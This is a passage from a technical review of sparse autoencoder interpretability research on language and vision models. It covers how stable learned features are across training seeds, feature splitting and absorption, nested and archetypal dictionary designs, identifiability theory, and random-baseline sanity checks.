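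Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it with the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so shared features need not be identical. But random directions are almost never that close, so a match is very unlikely to be an accident.

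Their first two SAEs had 32,768 features each and used activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. On Pythia, the similarities between paired features formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common, which suggests that the low share is not just a result of many pairs narrowly failing to count as matches.

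Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia activations, for a total of nine. About 35 percent of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

### How the result depends on the SAE

Earlier studies had reported more agreement between training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90 percent of features recurred. Those SAEs had smaller dictionaries and used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty, the design from the first section. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with this design than with TopK. Overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active on each token, and rose with longer training.

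A much larger study gives each feature its own measure of stability. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. They also applied the measure to other designs:

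| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU design is by far the most stable, but its reconstructions are worse. Learned thresholds improve stability less than ReLU does, but with a smaller loss of reconstruction accuracy. More training reduces the share of unstable features, but in the main TopK setting that share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

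These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, used half as many features and studied a different model. The pairing rule does not explain the gap, since both teams tried one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbours and found that the choice made almost no difference.

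Stability seems to depend on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of features was stable.

Researchers also need to check that the runs they compare are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. When two of these SAEs find the same features, some of the overlap may come from the shared seed.

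### Features with good descriptions that do not return

Paulo and Belrose tested whether unstable features are just noise, in which case their descriptions should score badly. They described every feature in two of their Pythia SAEs and gave each description a detection score, which averaged 0.72. Features that recurred in more runs tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

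For example, the description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" had a detection score of 0.87. The feature's partner in the other run fires on characters embedded in longer words, and the two have an alignment of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples to show such contrasts, so this one doesn't show how common they are. But it shows that a description can predict a feature very well even when training with a new seed would produce a dictionary without that feature.

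Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable and unstable features tend to have different kinds of descriptions. The word "substring" appears in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 percent of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4.1 and 32.0 percent. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with an accuracy of 0.88. The text of a description is therefore some evidence of whether its feature will return, though the description's score is a poor guide.

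Unstable features also matter less, on average, to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions that left out randomly chosen stable or unstable features. Because unstable features fire less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. However, an average over ordinary text can hide a rare feature that matters a great deal in a few situations.

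### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

Dictionary size could also change which features an SAE finds. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Their method, SAE stitching, adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

Suppose the small SAE's only active feature has the direction (1, 0), and it reconstructs the vector (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a feature from the larger SAE with the direction (0, 1) removes the error, so that feature supplies something the small SAE lacked. Adding a near-copy of the existing feature instead gives about (2, 0) and raises the error to about 2, so the near-copy should replace the existing feature.

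Leask and colleagues call features like the first one novel and features like the near-copy reconstruction features. They sorted features by decoder direction because testing every combination would take too much compute. For GPT-2, a feature counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. When they compared a dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768, 657 features in the larger dictionary (43 percent) were novel.

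One feature in the larger dictionary fires on "make sure". The most similar features in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The table compares the two SAEs' reconstruction errors on text where the "make sure" feature is inactive and text where it is active.

| Dictionary size | Error, feature inactive | Error, feature active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.23 | 2.52 | 0.29 |
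| 768 | 2.70 | 3.29 | 0.59 |

The smaller SAE gets worse by twice as much, and the other novel features show a similar pattern on average. So the small dictionary misses some information altogether, rather than just describing it more coarsely. The larger dictionaries show no sign of being close to complete either. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, and the last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304 features, reduced it from 1.21 to 1.14 with about the same number of active features.

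Stitching shows that a feature captures something in the activations, but not that the model uses the feature as a unit, since several different features could reduce the error equally well. The threshold between novel and reconstruction features is also a rule of thumb, which Leask and colleagues changed to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

### Taking the Einstein feature apart

Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, which suggested that larger dictionaries combine simpler features. The sparsity objective encourages this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape needs two active features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with one feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one. Training will tend to favour the nine combinations if the dictionary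 has room for them, even though the model represents only six properties.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 meta-features on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. On average, four meta-features were active for each decoder direction, and together they explained 55 percent of the variance.

The feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Leask and colleagues do not print the weights, but invented ones show how the arithmetic works. Suppose the Einstein direction has length 1, four of the meta-features are at right angles to one another, and their weights are as follows:

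$$d_{\text{Einstein}} = 0.5\,m_{\text{scientist}} + 0.4\,m_{\text{famous}} + 0.3\,m_{\text{German}} + 0.2\,m_{\text{capital E}} + r$$

The four named parts account for 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.54 of the squared length, close to the average in the study, and the remainder r accounts for the other 0.46. The named parts would describe Paul Ehrlich, another famous German scientist, about as well as Einstein, so whatever distinguishes Einstein may be in r. The decomposition shows that the direction has meaningful parts, but not that those parts are all it contains.

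Other decompositions are less tidy, such as that of the feature for the Android operating system, which breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether meta-features generally fit the feature they come from, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 percent by guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so a broad hint such as "science" would often have been enough to identify the right one.

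The meta-features also closely resemble the features of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary of similar size, which supports the claim that large dictionaries combine the features of small ones. But "Einstein" might still be one unit in the model, with a direction that overlaps with "scientist" because later layers handle the two in similar ways. The geometry of the directions is compatible with both accounts. A meta-SAE also has a sparsity objective and an arbitrary dictionary size, so the meta-features might not be atomic either.

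### Feature splitting and feature absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of one feature from a smaller dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Splits like this do little harm, since each feature can still have an accurate description and a reader can easily find both.

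Feature absorption is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seems to fire on tokens starting with S. It identifies these tokens fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Another feature fires instead, one that responds to variants of the word "short".

They then tested which of the two features the model used to spell the word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in activation space that best separates S words from the rest. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing only the part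 of the feature outside the S direction had no significant effect. The "short" feature had evidently replaced the S feature for this word.

A small calculation shows why training rewards this. Let "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and "short" be (0, 1). An ordinary S word such as "sand" then has the activation vector (1, 0), and the word "short" has (1, 1). Consider two SAEs with no biases, each with an S feature and a "short" feature:

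| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights, S feature | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Encoder weights, "short" feature | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Decoder direction, S feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder direction, "short" feature | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activations on "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
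| Sparsity penalty on "short", before multiplying by λ | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both SAEs rebuild both words perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption. If one S word in ten is "short", the total penalty for ten S words is 9 + 2 = 11 with separate features and 9 + 1.41 = 10.41 with absorption.

Chanin and colleagues prove this more generally. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), let p₁₁ be the probability that both properties are present, and let p₁₀ be the probability that only the general one is. If the penalty is the plain sum of activations, its expected value is

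$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises. With the penalty from the first section, which also counts the length of the decoder direction, the factor 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls more slowly. TopK has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of the K places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs.

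The usual scores barely detect the error in the S feature's description. A describing model sees only text where the feature fires, so it finds S words and writes "starts with S". In a fuzzing test, the marked tokens in the activating excerpts do start with S, and the marks in the other excerpts will seldom fall on "short". The description can therefore score very well although it is false for one word in ten. The other feature's description, "the word 'short'", predicts its activity perfectly but omits its role in spelling. The "sta" and "state" features from the second section seem to be another case.

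To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but the main letter features miss, and checked whether one other feature carries the information. The absorption rate rose with larger dictionaries and with sparser activations. They consider this rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several features carry the information together or where the main feature fires weakly. The test requires a concept with known right answers, so it covers only first letters, and we do not know how often a feature for something like deception has similar gaps. The test is still in use, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026), which applies it to a newer design.

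### Removing the reward for absorption

Absorption is a consequence of the training objective, so a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first m₁ features must rebuild the activation on their own, then the first m₂ must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. The main part of the loss adds up the errors at every level:

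$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the S feature. With separate features, it reconstructs "short" as (1, 0), an error of 1. With absorption, the S feature does not activate on "short", so the reconstruction is (0, 0), an error of 2. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ but now adds 1 to the error, so with λ = 0.1 it no longer lowers the total loss.

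On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE greatly reduced absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs of different sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature fired instead.

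These results show that at least one known fault comes from the objective and that researchers can reduce it. They do not show that the nested levels match levels in the model. The researcher chooses the size of each level, and if a general feature and a specific one end up in the same level, the objective still rewards absorption. Nesting also does not guarantee that the same features recur across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

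### Making training runs agree

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) addressed stability directly in *Archetypal SAE*, working with image models. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, they found an average similarity of about 0.5 between paired features from different runs. They interpreted this as roughly half the concepts surviving and half being new, although the same average could also mean that every feature had changed somewhat.

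Their remedy is to restrict where decoder directions can point. In an archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of real activation vectors:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

The vectors aⱼ come from the data, and training sets the weights wᵢⱼ. This keeps the directions out of regions that contain no data, so separate training runs agree much more closely. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from the rule, reconstructs about as well as standard SAEs. Fel and colleagues tested it only on vision models, so it may not do as well on language models.

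Restricting the dictionary can make runs agree without making the features any more real. In the extreme case, a random dictionary fixed in advance and used in every run would be perfectly stable. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether their dictionaries recover known classification directions and separate mixed images. Those tests are better evidence of the features' quality than the stability score is.

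Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that pessimism about whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same features is premature. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, because interpreting one run's features is of little use to anyone else if the next run has different ones. Their measure, the PW-MCC, pairs the features of two runs one-to-one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M.

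The average of 0.80 is compatible with the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because the first is an average similarity and the second is a share of features. If 70 percent of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38, the average would be 0.80, but 30 percent of the features would still have no real counterpart. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a typical published SAE would achieve.

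Rare features matched their partners less closely than frequent ones. Those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. A researcher would most need a search to find the rare features, but these are the least likely to reappear in another autoencoder.

Song and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of paired features were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs. The model rated only 20 pairs from each group, but when a direction reappears in another autoencoder, it usually gets a similar description.

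SAEs can match the true features closely and still agree less with one another, which makes consistency harder to use as a test. In an experiment with synthetic data, the dictionary had 160 features but the data contained only 80. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the spare capacity, which leaves several equally good choices for each true feature. But the 0.95 covers only the best 80 features of each dictionary, while the 0.77 covers all 160, so two runs could agree on every true feature and differ only in the surplus ones.

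Different runs can also share the same error. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so it should appear in run after run. Consistent with this, sparser activations raised the absorption rate in the study by Chanin and colleagues and increased agreement between TopK runs in the study by Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues cite a uniqueness theorem from sparse coding in support of their position, but it applies only under idealised conditions. Consistency is necessary for a unique set of features but doesn't show that the set is correct. It is still worth reporting, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends giving stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

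### Samples from one larger pool

A more hopeful explanation of seed dependence is that a model may have far more features than any dictionary can hold, so each run would find a different sample of them. The Supreme Court feature would then be real, and the second run would have missed it.

The figures from Paulo and Belrose rule out the simplest version of this idea, in which every feature in the pool has the same chance of turning up in each run. Two runs share 42 percent of their features, so that chance would have to be 0.42. About 1.3 percent of the features from one run would then be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸), but the observed figure was about 35 percent.

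A version with unequal chances fits much better. Suppose 38 percent of a run's features appear in every run, and each of the others has a 7 percent chance of appearing in any given run. Two runs would then share 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.07 = 42 percent of their features, and 0.62 × 0.93⁸ = 35 percent of a run's features would be missing from all eight other runs. But about 20,300 of each run's features would come from the rare group, so that group would need about 20,300/0.07 = 290,000 members, roughly nine times the size of the dictionary.

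This arithmetic would be the same whether the 290,000 are features of the model or only solutions that SAE training can end up in, so counting recurrences cannot tell us which they are. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of unmatched features fell as the number of runs grew, but along a curve that levels off above zero. If that pattern held with more runs, some features would never recur, but nine runs are too few to be confident that it would.

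Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of normal size from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as a standard SAE. A dictionary built from the features that reappeared least often did much worse. Pooling can therefore give researchers a more stable set of features to describe, but it requires training several SAEs. During the further training, some features shifted towards less stable directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

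Another explanation in the same study is that different runs describe the same region of activation space with different axes. A position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west, and neither pair of axes is part of the landscape. If a model uses a whole plane to represent something, many pairs of directions may describe it equally well, and the seed may determine which pair an SAE learns.

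Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also captured most of the unstable features in other runs. But these features have an effective rank of about 60 percent of the available dimensions, so the region they share is large, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for a single plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism accounts for every unstable feature. Where it does, the region is a stable property of the model's activations, but a description of one feature applies to a direction that would be different with another seed.

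## What theory, synthetic data and random baselines say about finding true features

Comparing training runs can show that they found different features, but not which run, if any, found the right ones. To judge that, researchers need cases where they know the answer in advance. Theory describes when data have only one correct decomposition. In synthetic data, researchers choose the true features themselves, and with random baselines they know that some part of the system has learned nothing.

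### When data determine the features

SAE training is a version of an older problem called dictionary learning. Suppose each activation vector is an exact sum of at most K directions from an unknown list of M:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,a_i$$

We observe many vectors x but neither the directions aᵢ nor the strengths zᵢ. The solution is unique if any two lists of M directions that describe all the data, using at most K directions at a time, differ only in order and scale. These differences don't matter because the numbering is arbitrary and doubling a direction while halving its strength leaves the sum unchanged.

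Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, credit Hillar and Sommer, among others, with proving that the solution is unique under certain conditions. These require that no two different sets of at most K feature strengths can produce the same vector, and that the data contain the possible combinations of K features in enough different proportions. With 16,384 features and 32 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁹ combinations, so no corpus could contain them all.

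Some gaps in the data make it impossible to identify the true features. Suppose a model represents "legal document" as (1, 0) and "formal tone" as (0, 1), but in our corpus the two always occur together and with equal strength. Every such text then has a vector that is a multiple of (1, 1). The true directions add up to (1, 1), but so do (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the single direction (1, 1) fits as well. A sparsity penalty favours the single direction. We could describe the resulting feature as "legal documents" or "formal tone", and either description would predict its activity perfectly. More texts of the same kind would not help. We would need a text that has one property without the other, such as a formal letter to a friend, with the vector (0, 1).

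Nested features cause a milder problem. Suppose "dog" fires only on texts where "animal" also fires. If their directions are d and a, and their strengths are z_d and z_a, then for any number λ

$$z_a\,a + z_d\,d = (z_a + \lambda z_d)\,a + z_d\,(d - \lambda a)$$

The right-hand side is another valid description. If λ is positive, both features fire on exactly the same texts as before, and only the "dog" direction changes. In that case, the data determine when each feature fires but not its direction, so a description of when it fires would still be true.

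A negative λ does more damage. If λ is −1 and the two features are equally strong on dog texts, the "animal" activation drops to zero, which is the absorption from the "short" example. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that "dog" is sometimes stronger than "animal". With λ at −1, the "animal" activation would then have to be negative, which isn't allowed.

### How trained autoencoders break the conditions

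Even when a unique solution exists, an SAE may not find it. Finding the best sparse description of a vector is hard even with a known dictionary, because active features interfere with one another. Classical algorithms choose features in steps, accounting for the features already chosen, while an SAE's encoder computes all of them in one pass. In the numerical example in the first section, two features that each had strength 1 came out as 0.72 before the bias. With dozens of features active, such errors can change which ones fire.

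Setting the L0 too low can also make an SAE learn false features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three equally common tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An SAE with two features that can use only one per token cannot rebuild the third vector from the true directions, so its total squared error over the three tokens is 1. If it tilts the first direction to about (0.85, 0.53) and uses it for both (1, 0) and (1, 1), the total error falls to 0.38. Minimizing the error therefore favors the false directions over the true ones. If the SAE could use both features on the third token, the true directions would give no error.

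Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this problem in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). According to Peng and colleagues, a badly chosen L0 makes the learned directions correlated, and the proposed remedy is to tune L0 until they are closer to right angles. In the example, the tilted direction has a cosine similarity of 0.53 with its neighbour, compared with 0 between the true directions. Tuning L0 this way assumes the model's own directions are nearly at right angles, which is doubtful for concepts with related meanings.

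### Repairing the autoencoder

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make SAEs better meet the theory's conditions. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same directions and activations on every input, apart from order and sign. The definition doesn't mention true features because nobody can check those in a real model.

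The paper's first theorem shows that two SAEs with the same dictionary can have entirely different features active on the same text. Take a dictionary that contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The vector (3, 3) is 3 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, but it is also 2 times the third plus 2 times the fourth. The theorem shows only that some dictionaries allow this, and the one in the proof is extreme, since all its directions lie in a space with no more dimensions than there are active features. The evidence for the abstract's claim that SAEs in general are "highly unstable" comes from experiments, not from this theorem.

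The second theorem gives conditions that rule this out. The main one concerns the dictionary D. For some small δ,

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

must hold for every set of strengths z on the features that are active on either of two randomly drawn inputs. Features that are likely to meet then have directions close to right angles, so they can't cancel or imitate one another. In addition, no two features may always fire together, and their strengths must vary enough. Two SAEs that meet these conditions agree up to an error that shrinks to zero as their reconstruction error does.

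After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics, and found that their original assumption about varying strengths was too weak. The theorem holds under a stronger assumption. They also state that the theorem does not show that an SAE has recovered the true features.

They tested three changes by adding them one after another to a TopK SAE with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. The first allows negative activations, so that one feature can cover two opposite directions. The second penalises dictionaries that violate the inequality, and the third replaces the encoder with one that corrects its estimate over five steps. The synthetic data used 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the real activations came from Pythia-160M. In the table, similarity is averaged over paired directions from different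 runs, and overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Synthetic, similarity | Synthetic, overlap | Pythia, similarity | Pythia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

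An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active features are the same. Feature descriptions from two SAEs with broadly similar dictionaries could therefore still give a reader quite different accounts of one token.

The synthetic results show how much the one-step encoder matters. With negative activations allowed, the runs nearly agreed on the dictionary, but fewer than half of the features active in either run were active in both. When the researchers kept those dictionaries and chose the active features with a classical step-by-step algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.914. The five-step encoder then made agreement almost perfect. (The plain TopK SAE was at a disadvantage here, because about half of the planted activations were negative and it could not represent them without a second set of features.)

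On Pythia, the five-step encoder gave the best reconstructions and the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is the training process. The reconstruction errors were also far from zero, at 0.15 to 0.18 on inputs of length 1, so the theorem guarantees little about these SAEs. Allowing negative activations helped on real data too, but the other improvements seen on synthetic data didn't carry over.

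### The atomic theory and its predictions

Peng and colleagues assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of "atomic" features, and work out what SAEs should look like if that is true.

Their uniqueness theorem compares the atomic dictionary, which has M features with at most K active, to any other dictionary that also describes every input exactly. The other dictionary needs at least K active features on some inputs, however large it is. If it has fewer than M features, it needs at least 2K active features on some inputs. If it has the same size and sparsity, it must be the same dictionary.

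The theorem assumes that strengths vary freely. This avoids the problem with the colours and shapes in the last section, where a dictionary of nine combinations needed one active feature instead of two. A single "blue square" direction can represent blue and square only in one fixed proportion, so it fails on a text where blue is strong and square is weak. If a model's properties are closer to being either on or off, an autoencoder could still learn the combinations instead of the separate properties.

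A real SAE is probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, so the theory also needs to say what an undersized dictionary learns. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. With a suitable L0 and a loss close to the best possible, an SAE of size m recovers atom i if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant C. For example, suppose five atoms are active on 90, 60, 40, 6 and 4 percent of inputs, and the SAE has three features. Then T(3) is 0.10, and if C were 5, the theorem would guarantee the first two atoms. A larger dictionary has a smaller tail, so it recovers the same atoms and some rarer ones.

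The guarantee is weak because, if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations. The theorem also assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, though a separate version covers nested atoms.

They derive three predictions and test them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The SAEs have 512 to 131,072 features.

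- Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match, at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, in each of the five larger SAEs.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features that are common in both. They shared between 26 and 59 percent, while principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data, never exceeded 15 percent.
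- A large enough SAE should recover both general and specific features. For word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features.

The last result concerns feature splitting. As the SAE grew, recovery of the feature for words beginning with "a" fell and then rose again, as the theory predicts. Medium-sized SAEs had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each including part of the general "a" direction, and no feature that fired on all "a" words. The largest SAE had a general "a" feature again. But the larger SAEs were also allowed more active features per text (a higher L0), and the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many. The wrong L0 may therefore explain much of the splitting.

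On this view, some confusing features are mixtures. One feature in the SAE with 4,096 features fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on questions about Autobots, the robots in the Transformers films. The largest SAE has separate features for each. An accurate description of such a mixed feature would have to list several subjects, and a search for any one of them might miss the feature.

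The theory fits these results well, but its evidence comes from embedding models, while most feature descriptions concern a language model's internal activations on individual tokens. Peng and colleagues say the next step is to test the theory on such activations. The matches also don't show whether the atoms are part of the model or only of the language it processes.

### Planted features and explained variance

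Researchers usually have no list of true features, so they judge SAEs by reconstruction quality. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction implies that an SAE has found the right features. They generated synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample, and trained SAEs with the same number of features and an L0 of 20.

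When all planted features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves training less room to find alternatives because it strictly limits the number of active features in every sample, while BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch.

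In a second trial, a few features were common and most were rare, as in real dictionaries. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. From the published frequencies, we can calculate that the most common 9 percent of the planted features account for about 59 percent of all activations, so an SAE could explain most of the variance without learning the rest. This can't explain the first trial, where all features were equally common. There, the space was so crowded that an SAE could fit most of a vector with the wrong directions.

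The planted features were independent of one another, unlike those in language. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. That is plausible for correlations between features, but not for interference between features active at the same time. If n random directions of strength 1 are active in a space of D dimensions, their combined interference with another direction is typically √(n/D). This is about 0.45 in the synthetic data, but only 0.26 for an SAE with 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The synthetic problem may therefore have been harder than the real one in this respect, but it still shows that high explained variance alone isn't enough to conclude that a dictionary has found the true features.

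### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues made baselines by fixing part of the SAE at random values and training the rest. One baseline freezes the decoder directions. Another freezes the encoder's weight vectors, so training can change only the threshold at which each feature activates and what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The "soft-frozen" baseline lets the decoder directions train but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

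They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability score is a detection score. Probing measures how well the best single feature classifies a known concept. For editing, they copied selected feature activations from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model then gave Japan as the country of Paris but still gave French as its language. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Where they tried two ways of drawing the random directions, the table uses the one from their main comparison.

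| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained one. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs uses the probing figure from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does well on everything. Across three models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three training runs per condition. Training clearly helps, though often not much on the tests people cite as evidence of meaningful features.

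A random encoder would make the interpretability result more surprising than a random decoder does, because a description covers when a feature fires, and the encoder determines that. Both decoder baselines train the encoder freely, so their features can respond to sensible groups of text even if their directions are arbitrary. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for descriptions, and it did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7. Some of those still had coherent descriptions, such as words expressing kindness and positive traits, so a few such features are weak evidence that a dictionary has found true features.

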